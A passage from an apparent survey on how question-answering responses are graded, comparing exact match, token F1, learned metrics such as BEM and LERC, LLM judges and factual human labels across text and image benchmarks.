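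Outdated references are uncommon. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out time-sensitive questions, whose answers change over time, from five benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. The stored answer was outdated for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. Time-sensitive questions make up only 10% of Natural Questions and 2% of TriviaQA, so outdated references affect about 2.5% and 0.8% of all questions in the two benchmarks. These figures may be too high, because human checkers found only about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers accurate. Outdated references penalise models that know the current facts. Depending on the model and the benchmark, models gave up-to-date responses that the benchmark would mark wrong on between 8% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

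### Answer equivalence

Comparing a response with a reference still requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Bulian and colleagues gave the most influential one. Given a question and the passage that contains both answers, a second answer is good in place of a first if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the relevant information in the first answer and omits none of it.
2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

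The relation is asymmetric. One question asks what is typical of Southern California weather besides many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the response is "rain", which fails the first condition because it leaves out the important word. If the two were swapped, the response would add relevant information and pass. Token F1 is 0.67 in both directions because its formula treats response and reference alike.

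Equivalence also depends on the question. In another item, the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most. "Secondary school" is as good an answer as the reference, "secondary school teachers", because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had been about schools, the two would not be equivalent. Occasionally, graders also need the passage. In one item, the question is who would run the world of the future according to Nikola Tesla. The reference is "women", and one system answered "Queen Bees". Only the passage shows that Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for women. Token F1 is 0.80 for "secondary school" and 0 for "Queen Bees", though both are equivalent to their references. "Rain" is not equivalent to its reference but scores 0.67, so no threshold on token F1 can classify all three answers correctly.

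Bulian and colleagues avoided the word "equivalent" in their questions to raters because people interpret it differently. Raters answered up to four yes-or-no questions: whether the second answer was completely different, whether it conveyed at least the same information without harmful additions, whether it removed important information, and whether it added misleading or excessive information. A pair counted as equivalent if the rater answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The responses came from systems that copy a short answer out of a SQuAD passage, and the researchers removed any that matched a reference exactly. They collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs. On the SQuAD development set, two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. Raters considered 55% of all pairs equivalent.

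The table gives the share of test pairs on which each metric agreed with the raters. The tuned thresholds are the ones that worked best on the training set.

| Metric | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Exact match rejects every pair because the exact matches were removed, so its 54.7% accuracy is the share of pairs that are not equivalent. BEM, the classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on these ratings, is clearly the best, but a better threshold for token F1 halves BEM's lead over it. The asymmetry also matters, since a version of BEM that treated the two answers interchangeably reached only 84.6%. The question matters less than the examples suggest. On responses from one system, BEM's accuracy was 89.3% given only the two answers and 90.7% given the question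 as well. Adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%.

These are early results on short answers that systems extracted from a passage. In that setting a response can hardly contain an invented fact, and the passage determines what is true. Bulian and colleagues warned that systems that write their own answers may add a false detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, and that BEM generally accepts these additions because it was not trained on such cases. BEM also still depends on good references. With one reference per question instead of up to six, the best system's BEM score fell from 97.0% to 93.0%, while its average token F1 fell from 95.0% to 87.3%.

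Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, extend the idea to responses from current models and use eight classes instead of two. From best to worst, the classes are exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers (all three equally good), correct answers with valid additions, partial answers, correct answers with false additions, invalid answers and contradictory answers. An alternative-correct answer to "Name three cities in Europe" may share no city with the reference. A language model helped to produce and label the 8,827 examples. People relabelled 1,638 of them, and their labels agreed with the originals at a kappa of 0.779.

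Graders can't assign several of these classes just by comparing the response with the reference. To tell a valid addition from a false one, they must know facts that the reference doesn't contain. The results of CAP, a metric that Yotkova and colleagues built to compare response and reference by logical entailment, are consistent with this. CAP separates exact answers from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but valid additions from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.69.

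### EVOUNA with factual labels

Feng and colleagues returned to EVOUNA and had people check the facts. They drew 998 responses, one per question, in nearly equal numbers from five systems and from responses previously labelled correct and incorrect. Nine automatic graders scored all of them before the new labelling began. Two annotators then labelled the same 400 responses. They saw the question and the response but no reference, looked up the facts themselves, and were not allowed to use language models. A response counted as correct if it answered the question without a material factual error. The 400 included all 167 responses on which FactForm, the researchers' own grader, disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges. The other 233 were drawn at random from the rest and weighted more heavily so that the results represent all 998. After a third annotator settled 44 disagreements, 272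 responses were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

About 30% of the responses that EVOUNA marks incorrect were true, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were false. The sample contains far more rejected responses than a good system would produce, so correcting the labels would change a typical accuracy figure by much less than 30 percentage points. If the old labels accept 80% of a system's responses and these rates hold, checking the facts adds 6 percentage points and removes 3.2, which raises accuracy to 82.8% but changes 9.2% of the labels. The 9.2% matters more for a test of metrics, because such a test compares verdicts on individual responses.

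Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight existing graders. PEDANTS, like BEM, is a small trained classifier. The three LLM judges used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and received the reference list. One chose one of five marks, one gave a score between 0 and 1, and one gave a right-or-wrong verdict. Because many of the graders give partial credit, the lenient error here is the average score of incorrect responses, and the strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct responses fall short of 1.

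| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five levels | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, 0–1 score | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
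| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

Exact match and token F1 are again far too strict, while BEM and PEDANTS are too lenient. BEM's lenient error of 0.395 is expected given its developers' warning about added detail, and it shows that 90% accuracy on extracted answers guarantees little about accuracy on other responses.

The LLM judges' strict errors have a different cause. Two of the three prompts told the judge to accept true alternative answers, but also to use only the evidence supplied, which was the reference list. A judge that rejects "Columbus" because the list has only "Cleveland" is following the second instruction. Part of its strict error therefore comes from gaps in the references rather than mistakes in comparing answers. Feng and colleagues had already seen this during development, on 26 responses that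 EVOUNA marks incorrect but their annotators judged correct. LLM judges that saw only references gave these responses average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from LLM judges that saw retrieved facts.

LLM judges don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. Each question had one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement, and the judge had to accept whichever matched the reference it was given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The drop nearly vanished when the replacement agreed with the judge's own knowledge, so the failures come from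 a conflict with that knowledge rather than from trouble with the task. Prompts with detailed instructions or examples did not solve the problem.

GPT-4o made errors by the standard of that experiment, but by a factual standard it was often right to reject the false reference. A judge like this applies the factual standard to questions it can answer without the reference and checks for a match with the reference on the rest, so its agreement with either type of human label will depend on the proportion of each kind of question.

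### How FactForm combines references with facts

FactForm uses the references first and looks for outside evidence only when they aren't enough to judge the response. A language model reads the question, but not the response, and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia. A program collects about 4,000 characters of passages, and a second call to the model condenses them into a short factual note. The response therefore cannot influence which evidence is found, and the same note is used for every response to the same question. In the test, 786 of the 998 notes contained an answer.

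The judge then receives the question, references, note and response, and fills in a form:

1. Does the response commit to one answer? A response without an answer gets 0, and one that offers several candidates gets 0.25.
2. Does the answer match a reference, or is it more specific and consistent with one? If so, it gets 1, and the judge does not consult the note.
3. If there is no match, does the note support or contradict the answer? Support gives 1 and contradiction gives 0.
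4. If the note is silent, a less precise answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. For a different answer, the judge relies on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.
5. Does the response contain a false statement about the very thing the question asks? If so, a program multiplies the score by 0.25.

The judge also estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the response. The final score is 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*, where *B* is the score from the form. "Columbus" differs from every reference, but the note supports it, so it scores 1.00.

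FactForm's strict error is half that of the best LLM judge. But its lenient error is higher than that of the right-or-wrong judge, partly because a loosely worded note can support a wrong answer. When asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, one system answered "9" instead of "8". FactForm accepted this because the note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9. It also rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed "Black Caps", an answer the annotators accepted.

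The comparison favours FactForm in one respect, since the labels follow the standard its makers designed it for. But they froze the method and the criteria for success before labelling, and extra information explains only part of its lead. When the three LLM judges also received the note, their balanced errors fell to between 0.095 and 0.097, still above FactForm's 0.077. Without the note, FactForm's error rose to 0.087. FactForm did worse than the right-or-wrong judge on responses that EVOUNA marks correct, with a balanced error of 0.244 against 0.192. Its lead may also depend on the model. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the 285 responses that all four LLM graders scored, and the others had about 0.050, though the intervals for the differences include zero. Terra had declined to score many of the contested responses, where FactForm gains most.

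### How labels can reverse a choice

Whether such grading errors matter depends on what people do with the labels, and Feng and colleagues studied one use in detail. Besides answering a question, a model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and an application can then withhold answers below some level of confidence. The stated probabilities are often unreliable, so developers adjust them with a rule that they fit to graded answers. Platt scaling passes the confidence through an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression through a series of steps that never goes down. A developer then keeps the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and label:

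$$R_\ell(a) = \sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - \ell_i)^2$$

Here *p<sub>ai</sub>* is the probability that rule *a* gives to response *i*, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the label, and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are equal and add up to 1. For two rules *a* and *b*, the difference on a single response is

$$(p_{ai}-\ell_i)^2 - (p_{bi}-\ell_i)^2 = p_{ai}^2 - p_{bi}^2 - 2\,\ell_i\,(p_{ai}-p_{bi})$$

Only the last term contains the label. If a grader's score *s<sub>i</sub>* replaces the human label *Y<sub>i</sub>*, the difference Δ between the two rules' Brier scores therefore changes by exactly

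$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

The effect of a grading error is proportional to the gap between the two rules' confidences, so it is zero where they agree. Rejecting a correct response always favours the less confident rule. In one case from the study, a model gave an answer with a raw confidence of 1, which was perfect by the human label because the answer was correct. An isotonic rule lowered the confidence to 0.72, and exact match marked the answer wrong. The gap is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 and the grading error is 0 − 1 = −1, so before weighting the response contributes −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 in favour of the isotonic rule.

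For the pilot, Feng and colleagues put 300 questions from three benchmarks to two models. They fitted rules with exact-match labels and chose one for each combination of model and benchmark. On 141 test answers with human labels, the chosen rules had a Brier score (lower is better) 0.239 lower than raw confidence when scored by exact match, but 0.103 higher when scored by the human labels, with an interval from 0.033 to 0.166. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rules had in effect been fitted to predict whether an answer would match the reference string, which 48% of the answers did, although 82% were correct. In an application that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones.

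A second round with 255 new questions gave a weaker result. On 144 test answers, the chosen rule was 0.121 better than raw confidence by exact match but 0.017 worse by human labels, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060 for the latter. That interval excludes zero only if refusals count as wrong answers. The pilot was also small, with 20 to 27 answers in each combination, and only one of the six combinations gave a clear result on its own. The identity holds for any data, so such reversals are possible, but these experiments don't show that they are common.

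There is also little independent evidence that a better grader leads to better choices. FactForm's scores favoured the same rule as human labels in both rounds, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the 998 EVOUNA responses, with confidence estimates from a separate model, FactForm led to a rule slightly worse than the best one, and containment, BEM, PEDANTS and all three LLM judges led to the same rule. Only exact match and token F1 led to a clearly worse one.

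### The case for each standard

Graders can compare a response with a reference quickly and without research, and they rarely disagree. Wang and colleagues report kappas between graders of 0.86 to 1.00 on ten sets of responses. The fact-checkers in the study by Feng and colleagues spent one to two minutes on each response and reached a kappa of 0.74. Their sample overstates the difference in agreement between the two tasks, because it includes so many responses on which automatic graders disagreed. Kappa was 0.50 on those responses and 0.85 on the others, so it would be between 0.74 and 0.85 on an ordinary sample.

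Some of the disagreement about truth comes from the questions. Kamalloo and colleagues, whose two graders reached a kappa of 0.73 when checking facts, traced most of the graders' disagreements to questions that were ambiguous ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), asked for a list, or depended on the date. To allow for such cases, a 2020 contest for question-answering systems let raters call a response "definitely correct" or "possibly correct". But *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) reports that different raters often chose different labels for equally plausible responses, and that their agreement about which questions were ambiguous had a kappa of only 0.23. Grading against a reference hides this problem because the reference fixes one interpretation in advance, so graders agree on judgements that a user who meant the question differently would dispute.

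Truth is the better standard for a benchmark meant to measure what a model knows, because users care whether Columbus is the largest city in Ohio, not whether an old reference file lists it as the answer. A match with the reference is the right standard when the reference defines the task, as when a question asks what a particular document says, even if the document is wrong. It may also be the only practical standard, for example when graders have not seen the video a question is about.

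Even if human graders judge answers by their truth, an automatic judge can still use references. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that LLM judges without a correct reference agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves, and that expert-written references largely solve this problem. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and gives the warning in its title. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had a balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error) of 0.645 with neither reference nor background knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. The last figure is high partly because the correct answers in that test repeated the reference. The same study concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is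 one of many.

Researchers can also collect both labels, one for matching a reference and one for truth, as has been done for 384 EVOUNA responses. If a metric rejects a response that is true and matches a reference, the metric is at fault. If the response is true but matches no reference, the benchmark needs a better list of answers, and a metric that only compares strings or meanings cannot be expected to accept the response.

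## Tests on text questions

Most of the data for meta-evaluation comes from text benchmarks, which differ mainly in the kind of answer they elicit. On SQuAD, systems traditionally copied a few words from a passage, so errors often came from copying the wrong words. Questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA have short factual answers, but a chatbot may give the fact within a longer paragraph. Answers in NarrativeQA are free phrases that need not appear in the story. Research questions lead to long reports with citations, and they have no single correct answer.

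### Free phrases and a learned metric

For *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers who had compared metrics in 2019 collected enough human scores to train one. The scores cover about 40,000 responses to questions from six datasets. Four of the datasets call for free phrases: NarrativeQA, MCScript (everyday stories in simple language), CosmosQA (blog posts) and SocialIQA (short social situations). In the other two, DROP and Quoref, systems mostly copy their answers from Wikipedia articles. The average reference answer is between 2.3 and 7.5 words long, depending on the dataset. Crowd workers read the passage, the question, the reference answer and the response, then rated the response from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("perfect"). Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.82 over the six datasets.

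The metric, LERC, is a BERT model that takes the passage, question, reference and response as one input and predicts the human score. Chen and colleagues first trained it to pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then to predict the human scores. For each dataset, they tested a version trained only on the other five. The table gives Pearson's *r* with the human scores. "Sentence similarity" is a BERT model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning.

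| Metric | NarrativeQA | MCScript | CosmosQA | SocialIQA | DROP | Quoref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| LERC | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

LERC leads on all four free-phrase datasets, by a wide margin on MCScript, but has no advantage where systems copy their answers. The high correlations on CosmosQA warrant some caution, because a metric can probably do well there just by detecting lightly reworded references. Most of the dataset's perfect-scoring responses came from back-translation, which rewords a text by translating it into another language and back, while GPT-2, a 2019 language model, seldom answered correctly.

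Chen and colleagues worried that a metric might look strong on the output of weak systems but fail on better ones, so they wrote 200 minimal pairs, each with a better and a worse response that differ in one respect. One reference describes Taylor "as someone who appreciates what Kendall does". "Taylor appreciates Kendall" received a 5 and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" a 1, but token F1 scores them equally because they contain the same words. LERC scored the better response higher in 80% of the pairs, compared with 54% to 66% for the other metrics and 50% for guessing.

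### Answers that share no words

Overlap metrics miss similarity between answers that share no words, and an average correlation can hide this. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) showed the problem in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* by separating pairs of answers that share at least one word from pairs that share none. For a question about the estimated number of plant species in the Amazon region, the reference was "40,000" and the response was "tens of thousands". The human rating was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but token F1 was 0.

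The researchers labelled 942 answer pairs from SQuAD and 425 from a German counterpart as different, roughly similar or equivalent. People wrote both answers in each pair, so the pairs show how people vary their wording rather than how systems go wrong. A third set had 3,658 system responses to Natural Questions, and 85% of them shared no words with the reference answer.

For the SQuAD answer pairs that share some words, token F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the human labels, and ROUGE-L had one of 0.56. For pairs with no shared words, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.10. Token F1 gives every such pair 0, even when the answers are equivalent, like "UV" and "ultraviolet". Because these scores are all the same, their correlation with the human labels is undefined, though Risch and colleagues list it as 0.00.

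Their own metric, SAS, puts both answers into one language model, which compares them directly instead of making a separate embedding for each. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.75 when the answers shared words and 0.56 when they didn't. On the system responses to Natural Questions, the correlations were only 0.54 and 0.31. SAS receives only the two answers, so it can't use the question to decide which differences matter. It was better than word overlap, but a correlation of 0.31 is far too low to replace a human grader.

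### Short and long responses to the same questions

By 2023, chatbots were writing whole paragraphs in reply to questions that earlier systems had answered in a few words. To include both short and long answers in EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to five systems: FiD, which composes a short answer from 100 retrieved passages; OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and ChatGPT-4; and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search. After they discarded unsuitable questions, each system had 3,020 responses to questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 to questions from TriviaQA, for a total of 24,790 across the five systems.

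The researchers themselves graded the responses against the reference answers. For convenience, one person graded FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, another graded ChatGPT-4 and a third graded Bing Chat. Differences between the systems' scores may therefore be partly due to differences between graders, though second graders rarely disagreed with the original labels.

The table shows how often each method matched the human label on Natural Questions. String matching means exact match for FiD and containment for the other systems. The LLM judge is GPT-3.5, which is also one of the systems being tested. The first row gives the base rate.

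| | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 68.9% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| String matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.5 | 75.1% | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3.5 judge, step by step | 90.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% |
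| Second human | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

The judge agreed with human judgement on 93.6% of FiD's short answers, the highest rate of any automatic method. On Bing Chat's long answers it agreed on 69.5%, ten points lower than accepting every answer would have scored, while containment agreed on 82.3%. The published precision and recall imply that the judge rejected 35% of Bing Chat's correct answers, compared with 6% of FiD's, and accepted about 12% of Bing Chat's wrong ones. Containment rejected 20% of Bing Chat's correct answers and accepted 8% of its wrong ones.

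Wang and colleagues suspect that extra information and unusual formatting confused the judge, even though they had removed Bing Chat's citations and closing questions before grading. Length is probably part of the cause, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the system, the formatting and the human grader also vary.

The judge's agreement with humans depended heavily on the prompt. Telling it to ignore background information lowered its agreement on Bing Chat's responses to 65.7%, and requiring it to give reasons lowered it to 55.6%. Four worked examples raised agreement to 75.3%, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 80.4%, still below containment and barely above accepting every response. Step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's agreement above containment's on ChatGPT-4 but lowered it by 3.4 points on FiD. A single agreement figure for "GPT-3.5 as a judge" therefore applies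 only to one prompt and one system's responses.

### The order of the five systems

Wang and colleagues also conclude that no automatic method ranks the five systems in the same order as people, but their figures for TriviaQA contradict this. The paper gives the human scores twice, once beside string matching and once in a list of every method's scores and ranks, and the two sets differ.

| Share of responses accepted | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT-4 | Bing Chat |
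|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | | | |
| Humans, beside string matching | 68.9 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| Humans, in the list of ranks | 69.7 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| String matching | 59.2 | 50.7 | 57.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 67.3 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| **TriviaQA** | | | | | |
| Humans, beside string matching | 81.5 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
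| Humans, in the list of ranks | 74.0 | 72.6 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| String matching | 73.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 79.6 | 72.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 72.8 |

Simple arithmetic shows which human scores are right. The responses that both a metric and the graders accept equal the metric's acceptance rate times its precision, and also the human acceptance rate times the metric's recall. Hence

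$$\text{human acceptance rate} = \text{metric's acceptance rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, string matching accepted 57.9% of the responses, with a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 76.2%. These figures imply that 72.9% of the responses were correct by human judgement, which fits the 73.0 in the first set but not the 63.0 in the second. The first set agrees with this calculation to within 0.2 points for all five systems on both benchmarks. The 63.0 may be a copying error, since the GPT-3.5 judge's score for ChatGPT is also 63.0.

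On TriviaQA, string matching ranks the systems in the same order as human judges, whichever set of human scores is used, because it understates every system's accuracy by nearly the same amount (7.4 to 8.1 points). On Natural Questions, it understates FiD's accuracy by 9.7 points and the other systems' by 14.5 to 17.0, which is enough to move FiD above ChatGPT. Compared with the consistent human scores, this is the only one of the ten pairs of systems that string matching ranks in the wrong order.

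On Natural Questions, the GPT-3.5 judge agrees with human graders on the order of only four of the ten pairs of systems, and it ranks Bing Chat last, while they rank it first. The human ranking is also open to some doubt, because Bing Chat leads ChatGPT-4 by 1.1 points on Natural Questions but trails it by 0.6 on TriviaQA, and different people graded the two systems.

### Later LLM judges on short facts

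The weakness that EVOUNA found in LLM judges largely reflects the models available at the time. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) already reported better results with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. Three graduate students graded 100 responses from each of three models on each benchmark. Kappa between a single judge and the human majority ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions and often needs longer answers. A majority vote of the three judges usually did better than a single judge. These kappas are rough because some depend on very few wrong responses. For example, the human graders rejected only four of Llama's 100 responses on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

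Relabelling by Feng and colleagues showed that, by 2026, LLM judges had overtaken containment on EVOUNA's own responses. Other recent checks found agreement above 90% on short facts. *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists of facts, and human graders marked 3,313 items from three models' lists. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, agreed with the graders on 92.8% of the items, a kappa of 0.793. A threshold on ROUGE reached a kappa of 0.735, so word overlap is still competitive when each item is short.

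*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The judge only had to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, which is much easier than answering the question. It agreed with one of the researchers on 120 of 124 answers, or 96.8%, after the team excluded three ambiguous ones. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 99%. The judge also classified 195 of 200 constructed answers correctly.

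*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), whose questions require web searches, reports Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between four LLM judges and a human. These results may be no worse than 92.8% agreement. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a correlation of 0.82 corresponds to about 91% agreement if half of the responses are correct and the judge wrongly rejects as many responses as it wrongly accepts.

The highest figures come from tests on constructed responses. In *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-5 correctly judged 97.6% to 100% of such responses when given correct references. But few of them were the partial or vague answers that cause trouble in practice.

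In studies that show the direction of the remaining errors, current judges tend to be slightly too strict. In *ListQA*, the judge's average scores were a little below the human ones for all three models. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) compared LLM and human labels on the same 455 TriviaQA questions. A small Qwen model was wrong 33.6% of the time according to the LLM's labels and 30.3% according to the human labels. Which of three methods for expressing confidence had the lowest error rate also depended on which labels were used, but the methods differed by only one or two questions.

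LLM judges become stricter when answers leave more room for interpretation. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which asks about statutes, an LLM judge agreed with people on 88.3% of responses. It was too strict on 10.8%, often because it rejected correct answers that weren't specific enough, and too lenient on 0.9%. Complexity alone doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter. *AMA-Bench* (2026) asks about long records of what an AI agent has done, and its judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the human labels on 92.67% of 300 responses.

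Long answers to short questions also remain a problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) ran its LLM judge ten times on each response, with increased randomness, to find unreliable verdicts. Modern systems often added more than the question required, and several recurring patterns in their responses led the judge to give different verdicts on the same response. The researchers revised the judge's prompt to handle these patterns.

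### Long reports

A research report has no reference answer to match, so many studies test an automatic judge by asking experts which of two reports they prefer and counting how often the judge's scores favour the same one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines what this test can establish, using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions.

The benchmark's LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives four scores and averages them. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers, according to a list that language models prepare for each question. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

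Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, on 200 questions. Two experts judged each of the three pairs in a set, and they gave the same verdict (first better, second better or tie) on 55.0% of pairs. The judge's average score agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit when one expert chose a tie and the other had a preference would raise the 55.0% to 82.9%, but this cannot be right, since half credit on all of the remaining 45% would give only 77.5%.

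The judge therefore agrees with experts almost as often as they agree with one another, but this doesn't show whether its four scores measure the intended qualities. To test this, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate each quality separately before ranking the reports. In one round, four experts chose questions close to their field, which gave 60 pairs. In another, all five wrote questions on topics they knew very well, which gave 75 pairs. The table shows how often each of the judge's scores agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their rating of the same quality.

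| Judge's score | Chosen questions: preference | Chosen questions: same quality | Own questions: preference | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The answer recall score agrees with the experts' ratings of coverage on well over half of the pairs, but it looks useless for predicting which report they prefer. Experts evidently don't choose a report for its coverage alone, and they also differ in what they value. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. There are only 60 or 75 pairs, three from each question, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be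 chance.

The citation scores gained less from the separate ratings, partly because the experts and the judge had picked different claims to check. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. Agreement rose to 69% on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on whether a given citation supported it. Most of the judge's remaining errors were lenient, unlike those of the judges on short facts. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not.

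Greater expertise did not increase people's agreement with the LLM judge. Agreement between the judge's average score and the experts' preference was 65.0% on the chosen questions and 57.3% on the experts' own questions. Hwang and colleagues infer that an LLM judge is more like someone with general knowledge of the field than a specialist. However, the two rounds used different questions, and one of the six systems had to be replaced.

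Hwang and colleagues repeated the preference test with other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Agreement varied far more with the choice of systems being compared. Experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs when the comparison included only the two best systems, and on 73.1% when it included only the best and the worst. Their agreement with the original judge rose from 43.4% to 83.7%.

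## Tests on questions about images

A question about a photograph can usually be answered in a word, such as "red" or "2". The standard score for these answers, VQA Accuracy, was introduced in 2015 and depends on how many of several human answers match exactly.

### VQA Accuracy

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions about photographs and drawn scenes, with answers to each question from ten different crowd workers. The instructions asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89% of the answers are a single word. If *n* workers gave the same answer as the system, the response scores

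$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

so three matching workers are enough for full credit. Before the comparison, a program applies much the same clean-up as for *SQuAD* and also turns number words into digits.

The official scoring code differs slightly. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it averages the score over all ten ways of leaving out one worker. This makes a system's score comparable with a worker's, since each worker has only nine other answers to match. If *n* of the ten workers gave the response, the omitted worker is one of them in *n* cases out of ten, so the score is

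$$\frac{n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n-1}{3},1\right)+\frac{10-n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n}{3},1\right)$$

An answer scores 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 if one, two or three workers gave it, and 1 if four or more did. If five workers call a wall "white", three call it "off-white" and two call it "tan", these answers score 1, 0.9 and 0.6. "Cream" and "The wall is white" both score 0 because no worker gave either answer.

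Agrawal and colleagues considered softer metrics but rejected them because embeddings often place "left" close to "right", and BLEU has no runs of words to compare when answers are one word long. Exact matching worked reasonably well because the models were trained on answers that the same kind of workers had written under the same instructions, so they learned the expected form as well as the content. A model without that training may write "on the right" where the workers wrote "right", and receive no credit.

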